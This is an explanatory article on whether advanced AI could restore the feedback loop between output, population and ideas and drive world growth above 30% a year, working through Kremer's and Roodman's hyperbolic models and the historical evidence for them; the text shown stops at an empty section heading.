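# Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth? Ideas, population and the demographic transition

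## What is explosive growth, and which economic ideas does the argument use?

Explosive growth means the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people came up with more ideas, so growth gradually sped up. This feedback loop broke around 1880, as families in the leading economies grew richer and had fewer children. Higher output no longer led to more inventors, and growth there settled near 2% per person a year. AI that could do research and most other work might restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on building AI systems much as it once spent it on feeding people. Davidson (2021) put the argument in this form in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and judged explosive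 growth this century plausible, though far from certain.

### The 30% threshold

Davidson's threshold applies to gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP grows at roughly 3% a year, a little faster than income per person in the leading economies, because the world's population is growing and poorer countries are catching up. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, at 3% in 23 years, and at 30% in 2.6 years. Over ten years, the world economy would grow by a third at 3% a year and become nearly fourteen times as large at 30%.

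A test based only on the annual growth rate can count recovery from a disaster as explosive growth. If a war halved world output and rebuilding then raised it by 40% in a year, that year would pass the 30% test even though the world was still poorer than before the war. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, avoid this by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

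Some economists use the word "explosive" differently. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whatever the level. A world economy growing at a steady 35% a year would pass the 30% test but would not be explosive in this second sense. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year was an acceleration, but it took thousands of years, so nobody alive at the time could have noticed it. The dispute over AI is about the 30% threshold, and acceleration matters mainly as a way of reaching it.

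### Growth that speeds up

One equation covers the main cases. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied it to world population in 1960, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model of GWP on it:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is the amount it adds per year, and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. B therefore determines whether a larger economy grows faster or slower than a smaller one.

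| Value of B | Growth rate as the economy expands | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Falls | Slower than exponential: each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 0 | Stays at s | Exponential: doublings come at fixed intervals |
| Above 0 | Rises | Hyperbolic: doublings come faster and faster, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date |

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from GWP figures reaching back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. Figures that old may not support a reliable estimate, but this one illustrates how hyperbolic growth looks unremarkable for most of its course, with nearly all of the change coming at the end. Each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. Starting from 3% a year, growth would take about 55 years to reach 30%, by which time the economy would be about 66 times its starting size. Six years later, the equation gives an infinite economy.

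Growth can also keep accelerating without output ever becoming infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dy/dt = y·log(y), where the growth rate rises without limit but y is finite at every moment. An early version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, calls a growth rate that rises without bound a "Type I" growth explosion and infinite output in finite time a "Type II" growth explosion. So an argument that output can never become infinite does not rule out accelerating growth.

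### Why ideas are unlike machines

What an economy produces depends on how many people work in it, how much equipment and how many buildings they have to work with, and how good their methods are. Economists often write this as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (the equipment and buildings), L is labour, and A is technology. The usual measure of A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital contributes, and a value of about one third fits today's economies. Doubling capital alone then raises output by 26%, and doubling labour alone raises it by 59%. Each falls short of doubling because the other input becomes scarce. Davidson's illustration is a world that keeps making laptops: the first ones help a great deal, but in the end nobody is left to use the next one.

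Doubling capital and labour together exactly doubles output. This follows from the replication argument, in which a firm doubles what a factory makes by building an identical factory and staffing it with equally skilled workers. The second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the same design, so it needs no new invention.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) built a theory of growth on this observation, and Romer later shared a Nobel prize for the work. A design is non-rival, meaning that any number of firms can use it at once, whereas machines and workers are rival because one firm's use of them prevents another's. Romer's example is a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. The company can double the storage it produces by adding a second factory and another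 100 workers, with no further engineering. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it might have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling everything, including engineering, would then triple the storage. Economists say that production has increasing returns when doubling every input more than doubles output.

In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) explains how this affects living standards. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person. A larger population with more inventors can make everyone richer, which would be very hard to explain if ideas wore out or ran short like machines.

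The replication argument assumes that the second factory gets its own copy of every rival input, but the supply of land and minerals is limited. This slows growth somewhat even when every other input doubles. The size of the effect depends on how much land and minerals contribute to production, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the share of natural resources in income below 5%.

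### Inputs that grow with output

Increasing returns speed up growth only if more output leads to more of the inputs. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Capital is accumulable in every standard model, because an economy that produces more can invest more. Technology is accumulable if richer societies pay for more research. Labour was accumulable while food limited population, but stopped being so once rising incomes came with smaller families.

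Suppose that doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubles output, and that a constant fraction s of output goes into new inputs. After a doubling, the economy adds more than twice as many new inputs each year to a stock that is only twice as large, so the stock's percentage growth rate rises with each doubling. In symbols, if K is the stock of inputs and output is K^a, then K grows at the rate s·K^(a−1), which is the growth equation above with B equal to a − 1. Growth is hyperbolic when returns are above one (a > 1) and exponential when they are exactly one.

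Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, illustrates the difference with a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input that can grow gains as many units as the economy produces. Roodman follows the case where all four inputs grow, and output rises from 1 to 4 to 36. The table extends this case by one generation and compares it with two more restricted economies under the same rule, with equal weights on labour, capital and skills.

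| Generation | Output if only capital grows | Output if labour, capital and skills grow | Output if technology grows as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 8 | 1,764 |

If only capital grows, output growth falls from 26% per generation to 13%. If all the rival inputs grow, output doubles every generation. If technology grows too, output is multiplied by 4 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 49 in the third.

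### How hard new ideas are to find

That last column is too generous, because it lets technology grow as easily as the stock of factories. In Romer's disk-drive example, twice the engineering bought a design only one and a half times as good. Growth economists describe the production of ideas with an equation that goes back to work by Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort, measured in researchers or spending, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ captures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, research difficulty, measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. (Some authors write φ for 1 − β.) Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ·R^λ·A^(−β), so when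 β is above zero, a fixed research effort produces ever slower growth. Models of AI progress now use the same form. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, A measures the quality of AI software.

Estimates of β for the whole economy are high. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.1 for the United States between 1930 and 2015, a figure Roodman also uses. If λ is 1, research effort must then rise nearly ninefold each time technology doubles just to keep TFP growing at the same rate. This might seem to rule out acceleration.

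The conclusion does not follow, because research effort can grow too. Suppose spending on research rises in step with output. For technology to grow steadily, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as output. Write a for the combined exponent on the other accumulable inputs. Growth of 1% in output then brings back λ/β of a percent through technology and a of a percent through those inputs. If the two add up to more than one, growth feeds on itself and accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition, in different letters:

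a + λ/β > 1

With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, λ/β is 0.32. If capital is the only other accumulable input, a is about 0.33, the sum is 0.65, and growth does not accelerate. If labour is accumulable as well, a is 1, the sum is 1.32, and growth accelerates. Roodman recalculated β with research measured as inflation-adjusted spending, which suits this condition better, and got 4.0. The sums fall to 0.58 and 1.25, still below and above 1. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends largely on whether labour grows with output, which is why the fall in births matters so much to the argument and why AI that can replace workers would too.

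However, the calculation depends on the form of the production function. In Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing that capital and labour are currently no easier to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, and perhaps harder. If some inputs or tasks are harder to replace than the formula assumes, the condition is too optimistic.

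### What a model's infinity means

In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues extended their population curve until it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with the day of the week evidently a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The economist Robert Solow joked about growth models of this kind, distinguishing a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that does so "before Christmas".

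Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Simple equations leave out effects that are negligible at first but overwhelming later. This is also true of exponential models. Bacteria in a dish double until they run short of food, but biologists still find the exponential model useful for the early hours. If a hyperbolic model reaches infinity at a certain date, some effect missing from the equation must have become dominant by then.

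One factor missing from the equation is the months or years it takes to design a better machine, build it and put it to work. In the equation, each improvement is instantly available for making the next. Ord proves that if a turn of the loop always takes at least some minimum time, output stays finite at every date, however much each turn adds. Roodman's generations behave this way. The next entry in the last column of the table would be above three million, and every later entry would also be finite.

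Whether growth reaches 30% depends on how large the economy gets before the model fails. In the example with B at 0.55, growth passes 30% when the economy is 66 times its starting size. A limit would rule out explosive growth along that path only if it took hold before the economy reached that size.

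## How did more people and more ideas speed each other up?

For most of history, labour grew along with output because better harvests kept more people alive. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a short model of the ideas feedback loop on this fact. The model predicts that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so a world of two billion people has twice the population growth rate of a world of one billion.

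### From a better plough to more inventors

In the model, people produce output by working a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

Here Y is output, A is technology and p is population. The equation leaves out capital, but adding it changes little. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra farmer leaves less land for the others. Kremer takes α to be two thirds, which gives land a third of output. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), so doubling the population then lowers it by 21%.

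The next ingredient is the Malthusian assumption, named after Thomas Malthus, whose essay of 1798 argued that population presses against the food supply. At some level of income per person, written ȳ, births and deaths balance. Above that level population grows, and below it population shrinks. ȳ need not mean bare survival, and it can differ between countries because the incentives to have children differ. Kremer first supposes that population adjusts at once, so that income per person always equals ȳ. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives the population that a given technology can support:

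p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the outer exponent is 3. If a better plough then raises A by 10%, income per person rises by 10% at first, more children survive, and population grows until it is 33% larger. By then, crowding has pushed income per person back to where it started. The exponent also means that population grows three times as fast as technology, or 1/(1−α) times as fast in general.

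Invention closes the loop. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone can use the result, so twice as many people produce twice as much progress for all. If each invention also improves technology by a certain percentage, and not by a fixed amount, then technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

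where g is research productivity per person. Multiplying by 1/(1−α) turns this into the growth rate of population:

(dp/dt)/p = b·p, with b = g/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B equal to 1. Output follows the same path, since income per person stays at ȳ. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B implies a gentler acceleration, but of the same kind. Integrating the equation gives the population after t years, starting from p0:

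p(t) = p0/(1 − b·p0·t)

The denominator reaches zero after 1/(b·p0) years, when the equation gives an infinite population. Kremer's assumptions provide an economic reason for the kind of curve von Foerster and colleagues had fitted.

### Each doubling takes half as long as the last

Kremer estimated b at 0.524% a year per billion people, using population figures going back a million years. With α at two thirds, this means a billion people improve technology by only about 0.17% a year. A population of p0 takes 1/(2·b·p0) years to double, so a population twice as large doubles in half the time.

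| Population | Growth rate at the start | Years the model needs | Years in Kremer's population data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 billion | 0.26% | 191 | about 250 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.52% | 95 | about 110 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 1.05% | 48 | about 44 |

The last column is interpolated between the dates for which Kremer gives a population. Kremer chose b to fit the same data, so the column is not an independent check. Still, it shows how far the world's population growth was from exponential, since all three doublings would then have taken equally long.

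Under the equation, population becomes infinite only 48 years after reaching 4 billion. The world passed 4 billion around 1974, and by then population growth had already started to fall.

### When food set the size of the population

The Malthusian assumption can work in two ways. When food is scarce, more people die, which demographers call the positive check. When wages are low, people marry later or have fewer children, which is the preventive check. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, finds that these checks weakened quite suddenly in the early nineteenth century. After 1814, bad harvests no longer pushed deaths above births in the country as a whole. The long-run link between wages and birth rates also disappeared, and population growth rose from 0.4% to 0.8% a year.

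German wages showed no lasting rise or fall between 1816 and 1870, even though food had largely stopped determining the size of the population. Technology apparently improved just fast enough to offset the effect of a growing workforce on wages. Flat wages are therefore weaker evidence for the Malthusian assumption than they seem.

The assumption that population adjusts immediately to new technology is false, since even well-fed people can raise only so many children. The error was small while technology improved slowly, because population had centuries to catch up with each improvement. As progress sped up, population fell behind and income per person began to rise. Kremer attributes the later fall in population growth to this rise in income.

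### More heads or more pressure?

The idea that more people means more invention is much older than Kremer's model. Simon (1980), in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, traces it to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, made the argument in modern terms. If 0.05% of people are geniuses, to use his illustrative figure, a larger population contains more of them. If the additional people get as much education and equipment as everyone else, their talents will develop as well.

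Kuznets expected knowledge to grow more than in proportion to population. Discoveries in one science help others, so a larger group can explore more of the connections between fields, and creative work seems to flourish where many people in a field can meet. Richard Quandt, an economist who commented on the paper, was inclined to agree but thought that only data could settle how large the effect was.

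The condition about education is serious. Kuznets was writing about rich countries and thought that few of the paper's arguments applied to poor ones, which lacked the capital to school and equip a growing population. Kremer applied the idea to a million years in which nearly everyone was poor. This is less of a stretch than it seems, because the model works even if the average person is not very inventive, as long as inventiveness per person does not fall much as the population grows.

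Inventors don't have to be scientists. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2*, Simon's examples include a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat and the miners of Cornwall, who bid for the right to dig particular parts of a mine and kept a share of the ore's value. To bid well, the miners had to judge the rock, and they became so good at it that they were in demand at mines on four continents.

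The demographer Ansley Coale objected, in a letter that Simon quotes, that classical Athens had only a few thousand educated people and that Renaissance Florence was no larger than Trenton, New Jersey. These examples are strong evidence that inventiveness per person varies enormously. Kremer accepts that institutions can matter more than population size over short periods or when comparing countries. The long-run link between population and progress still holds as long as differences in inventiveness average out and are unrelated to population size. Florence's scholars also drew on Greek, Roman and Arabic work, so far more people contributed to their ideas than lived in the city.

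Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, offered a different explanation of how population affects technology, arguing that population growth often leads farmers to adopt more intensive methods. The older view, as Elwell describes it in *Ester Boserup on the Evolution of Agriculture*, was that farming improved first and population grew as a result. Farmers with plenty of land can clear a plot, plant it for a while and then leave it fallow for years. As the population becomes denser, they shorten the fallow periods and plant the same land more often, a sequence that *Farm forests, seasonal hunger, and biomass poverty* sets out stage by stage. Intensive farming yields more per acre but takes more work, so farmers have little reason to adopt it until they run short of land.

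Modern evidence supports part of this. According to *Provisioning an Early City*, a study of farming around Angkor in Cambodia, research on small farms in sub-Saharan Africa generally finds that farmers in more densely populated areas use more fertiliser but have smaller farms and earn less per farm. Crowding led these farmers to work their land harder, but the gains apparently did not make up for having less land.

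The difference between Kuznets and Boserup is clearest for two isolated islands that have equally good land and the same number of people per acre, but where one is ten times the size of the other. Boserup's population pressure is equally strong on both. On Kuznets's argument, the larger island has ten times as many potential inventors, and in Kremer's simple model its technology grows ten times as fast. Kremer also objects that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, whereas for most of history income and the pace of technological change rose together. This is a good argument against hardship as the main source of new technology, but it does not rule out Boserup's account of why farmers take up laborious methods they already know.

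In 1988, Ronald Lee combined the ideas of Malthus and Boserup in what *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* calls the first dynamic model to include both effects. Better technology raised population, crowding led to better technology, and growth accelerated. Kremer kept this structure but replaced crowding with the number of inventors. In Lee's model, faster population growth lowers incomes at first, perhaps for several centuries, and raises them only later, so someone with 500 years of good records might see only the fall in incomes.

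### If ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simple model is generous about invention. It sets research difficulty, β, to zero, so that a thousand people improve an advanced technology by the same percentage as a primitive one. It also sets λ to 1, so that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. The more general version is the research equation introduced earlier, with the whole population as the research effort:

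dA/dt = g·p^λ·A^(1−β)

(Kremer writes ψ for λ and φ for 1 − β.) Under the Malthusian assumption, 1% more people goes with (1−α)% better technology. The extra people raise the growth rate of technology by λ%, and the greater difficulty of improving a more advanced technology lowers it by β(1−α)%. Population growth is therefore proportional to p^(λ − β(1−α)), and it accelerates when

λ > β·(1−α)

This is the condition a + λ/β > 1 again, with a equal to α because land cannot grow. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes this condition as a race between technical progress and the diminishing returns from a fixed supply of land.

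If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, β is 1. With λ at 1 and α at two thirds, the population growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3). Doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59%, so growth still accelerates, but less sharply than in the simple model, where the growth rate doubles. If capital is included and land's share of output is only a tenth, the exponent rises to 0.9, close to the simple model's 1.

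A higher β could stop the acceleration. With λ at 1 and land's share at a third, β has to be below 3 for growth to accelerate. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for the modern United States is just above that limit. With land's share at a tenth, β could be nearly 10. Whether the condition held therefore depends on how much land mattered in the past, which nobody knows precisely, and on whether an estimate from American research since 1930 applies to the development of early technologies such as ploughs and sails.

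Kremer worked out values for both exponents by combining two observations:

1. For most of history, population growth was roughly proportional to population. With α at two thirds, this requires λ − β/3 = 1.
2. In the modern period, technology grew at about 2% a year while population in the leading economies grew at about 1%. If population grows at a constant rate, whatever the state of technology, then technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. λ must therefore be twice β.

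Solving the two equations gives β = 3/5 and λ = 6/5. In Kremer's notation, the exponents are 2/5 on technology and 6/5 on population. Doubling the population multiplies the flow of new ideas by 2.3, which is consistent with Kuznets's view that inventors help one another more than they hinder one another.

These values are hard to reconcile with a β of 3.1. Much of the gap comes from how each calculation measures research. Kremer assumed that research effort grows in step with population, at 1% a year. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort directly and found that it had grown much faster. If that faster growth produced only ordinary growth in technology, ideas must have been getting harder to find much more quickly than Kremer's values imply. Kremer's exponents show that one equation can roughly describe both ancient and modern growth, but they are poor estimates of how hard research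 is today.

In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth is still the fundamental driver of long-run growth, and the allocation of resources to research determines how strongly population growth affects productivity.

Technology could in principle have accelerated without help from population, if each idea made the next one easier to find. To match the history of population growth, the exponent on technology would then have to be about 4, so doubling the level of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Kremer notes that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such jump in its growth rate. An exponent that was 4 for most of history and then dropped below 1 would fit, but Kremer doubts this because it would mean that each idea became less helpful in finding the next just as organised science was replacing tinkering.

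### Duplicated effort

When many people look for ideas at once, some of them will find the same ones. In Simon's model of invention, every worker combines two existing ideas into a new one in each period. A hundred ideas can form about 10,000 ordered pairs, so with 1,000 workers the chance that someone else chooses the same pair is roughly 10%. With a thousand ideas there are about a million pairs, and the chance falls to roughly 0.1%. Because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inventors, duplication becomes rarer, and eventually each extra worker adds one extra idea.

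If technology is the number of ideas, this result corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1, where population growth is proportional to p^(2/3).

The model's obvious weakness is that people do not choose problems at random. If everyone could recognise the most valuable problem and had the skills to work on it, most of their effort would be wasted on duplicating each other's work. Simon replied that few people can move between fields and that even eminent scientists disagree about what is worth pursuing. Simon also argued that duplication of the greatest discoveries had not become more common. Simon could think of no great case since Newton and Leibniz, but overlooked Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently. The model also treats all combinations as equally useful, when most pairs of ideas produce nothing useful. It gives good reason to think that a larger population need not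 run out of things to try, but it cannot show how many would be useful.

### Poor inventors and borrowed technology

Hungry people with no schooling may invent less than comfortable ones, so a larger population could slow progress by making everyone poorer. Kremer allows for this by letting each person's inventiveness rise with income. If it rises in proportion, doubling the population while technology stays the same lowers both income per person and each person's inventiveness by 21%, but with twice as many people, total invention still rises by 59%. For the extra people to reduce total invention, inventiveness would have to increase faster than the cube of income. Including capital, with land's share at a tenth, raises that threshold to the seventh power.

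Over long periods the problem mostly disappears. In the Malthusian world, population grew because technology had improved, so income and inventiveness per person stayed about the same. Extra people could do harm if births rise for reasons unrelated to better technology, such as a government policy or a change in how many children people want.

China and India look like counterexamples, since both have had enormous populations for centuries and neither led the industrial revolution. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, Simon answered that poor countries can educate fewer of their people. For the earlier period, he accepted David Hume's explanation that Europe's many small, competing states limited the power of rulers and left people freer to learn and experiment, while China was a single empire under one authority. This may well be right, but the model includes the effects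 of education and political institutions in g without explaining them.

Countries also do not have to invent the technology they use. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology mostly invented elsewhere. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but can draw on ideas from at least as many. As long as technology eventually spreads, even after a very long delay, the model does not predict that populous countries will grow faster than small ones.

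Contact between people therefore matters as much as their number. Milton Friedman, commenting on Kuznets, noted that trade can enlarge a market without the drawbacks of a growing population. He also gave an example of how the exchange of knowledge could shrink without a change in population. India was then moving its universities from English to regional languages, which threatened to split one scholarly community into several.

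In Kremer's equation, p is the number of people among whom ideas can spread. For most of history, ideas could eventually spread across a large part of the world. But after rising seas covered the land bridges at the end of the ice age, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania each had a separate population with its own p. Kremer could therefore compare how far technology had advanced in each by 1500.

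## Does the historical record show the loop at work?

History broadly fits the ideas feedback loop. Isolated populations with more land and people ended up with better technology, and the world economy grows far faster now than in the ancient world. But the figures from before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, and other causes could have produced much of the same pattern.

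### Five populations that could not share ideas

Rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island after about 10,000 BC, and Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, those with more land had more potential inventors and should have advanced further.

By 1500, the technology of five regions cut off from one another by the sea ranked in exactly the order of their land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The first four regions can be ranked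 in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match land area one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance is 1 in 120.

Kremer also used the simple model to predict each region's population density. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre, the estimated world average in 10,000 BC, and chose the value of b that made the model fit the Old World. Because growth in the model depends on a region's total population, density hardly changes in the small regions over 11,500 years but rises sharply in the Old World.

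| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that Australia was about as thinly populated as Tasmania, despite having more than 100 times the land. For the Americas, it predicts only about a sixth of the recorded density. It also requires b to be 3.35% a year per billion people, more than six times the 0.524% that Kremer estimated from world population. Starting with more people in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the American prediction to about 0.2, which is closer, but these adjustments only weakly support the model because they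 were made after seeing the recorded density.

The odds of 1 in 24 and 1 in 120 are evidence only against a random order. Any other theory that predicts the same order fits equally well. In Jared Diamond's 1997 explanation, people who lived among more wild species suitable for farming and herding took up agriculture earlier, and their food surplus supported specialists who developed writing, science and states. A larger landmass is likely to have more such species, so land area could predict technology even if the number of inventors made no difference.

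Tasmania is harder to explain this way. Neither Tasmanians nor mainland Australians farmed, yet the mainlanders had better tools. Diamond had earlier attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. But Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. A small group may have trouble both finding new ideas and keeping old knowledge, and Kremer's simple model leaves out the loss of knowledge.

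Britain's history suggests that contact with other populations mattered too. The island fell behind the Continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Migrants from the Continent brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

### Did better technology lead to more people?

The loop also depends on better technology making the population larger, not just richer. Kremer assumed this, and Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries in AD 1, 1000 and 1500.

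Simply comparing technology with population would not show which caused which, since a dense population might also improve technology. Ashraf and Galor therefore measured each country's technological head start by how long ago its people had taken up farming. To isolate the part of that head start due to nature, they used the number of domesticable species that lived there in prehistoric times. These species strongly affected who farmed first, but had much less to do with how productive the land was later, once crops and livestock had spread.

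Countries with an earlier start had denser populations at all three dates, but no detectable advantage in income per person. The estimated effects on income were about a tenth as large as those on density. Similarly, where technology had improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1, population density rose more over the next thousand years, while income hardly responded.

This is what the Malthusian assumption predicts, but the population figures may partly rest on that same assumption. They come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that advanced farming supported more people, a study using their figures will find that it did.

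Many of the countries are also not separate observations. The atlas often gives one figure for a whole region, and Ashraf and Galor gave every country in such a region the same density. According to Guinnane, this applies to three-quarters of their countries in the Western Hemisphere. The result still gives some support to the Malthusian assumption, but less than it would if each country were a separate observation.

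### Growth and population over a million years

Kremer's other test uses world population data to check the simple model's prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to population. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, large populations would have grown no faster than small ones.

Kremer divided the years from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. Growth rose by an estimated 0.524 percentage points a year for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92).

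Most of this fit comes from recent centuries. Of the 37 periods, 21 begin before 1500, and growth was below 0.2% a year in all of them. The table compares recorded growth with 0.524% times the population in billions, and its last row adds recent UN estimates.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth on Kremer's line | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 million | 0.004% | 0.069% |
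| 500–200 BC | 100 million | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| AD 1–200 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1200–1300 | 360 million | 0.19% | 0% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 2026 | about 8.3 billion | 4.3% | about 0.8% |

In the fourth millennium BC, the recorded growth rate was almost twenty times the rate on the line. The gap is too small to see on a graph that runs up to 2% a year, but it adds up over thousands of years. If a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC had followed the line, it would have reached only 5.3 million by 1500, instead of 425 million. If the ancient figures are roughly right, growth did not rise in strict proportion to population.

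A gentler acceleration would fit the earliest periods better, but it would not explain why growth averaged 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC and only 0.04% in the first thousand years AD, when there were more people. Either something held growth back for a thousand years or the figures are wrong.

When Kremer gave long periods more weight than short ones, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62. Using only the periods after 200 BC also made little difference. Deaths in the Mongol conquests and the Black Death explain some of the departures from the fitted line, such as the lack of growth in the thirteenth century.

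Random errors in the population figures should also make the pattern harder to find. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast. Small populations then appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

Even a perfect fit would not prove that population caused the acceleration. Kremer found that some exponential functions of the date predicted growth so well that population added no explanatory power. He argued that few obvious economic variables grew in that way, whereas economic theory gives a reason for population to matter. That is a fair reason to prefer the population model, but it rests on theory rather than on the regression.

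### The population curve reaches its last day

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Kremer notes that they were electrical engineers and had no economic model behind their equation. Roodman suspects they picked the date fairly informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

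Kremer's line described population well for centuries, but it implies that today's population should be growing more than five times as fast as it is. Kremer expected this shortfall in 1993, because in the fuller version of his model people choose smaller families as they grow richer. The line stopped fitting once the relationship between income and family size changed.

### An infinite economy in 2047

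Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to GWP instead of population, arguing that output better measures a society's capacity for innovation. In 1990 dollars, the preferred series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The model also includes random shocks whose effects carry forward, so an epidemic can delay everything that follows, and the model produces a range of possible histories.

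Recorded GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In the median simulation starting from the 2019 economy, GWP reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Roodman calculates the chance of never reaching infinity at about 1 in 10^69. He assumes the equation will continue to hold, so the figure is not evidence of whether it will.

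The model fits the past three centuries less well than the longer record. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, the simulated economy in 1820 was smaller than the real one in 95% of runs. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after Roodman added the earlier industrial growth to the data. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

The recent shortfall in growth delays the date at which the curve reaches infinity. For a curve with B at 0.55 to reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. The actual rate was about 3%, and the same curve starting from that rate reaches infinity around 2080.

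The date also depends on which data go into the model. Fitting it to population instead of GWP gives a median year of 2175. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, finds similar instability when it extrapolates from different periods. Growth between AD 0 and 500, extrapolated forward, reaches infinity between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 reaches it around 2100.

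To check whether errors in the oldest figures could be driving the result, Roodman raised them all or lowered them all by up to a factor of 2.7. The median year moved only to 2043 or 2050. This check does not cover errors that differ from one date to the next, or estimates that historians chose because they lay on a smooth curve.

### A few eras with steady growth

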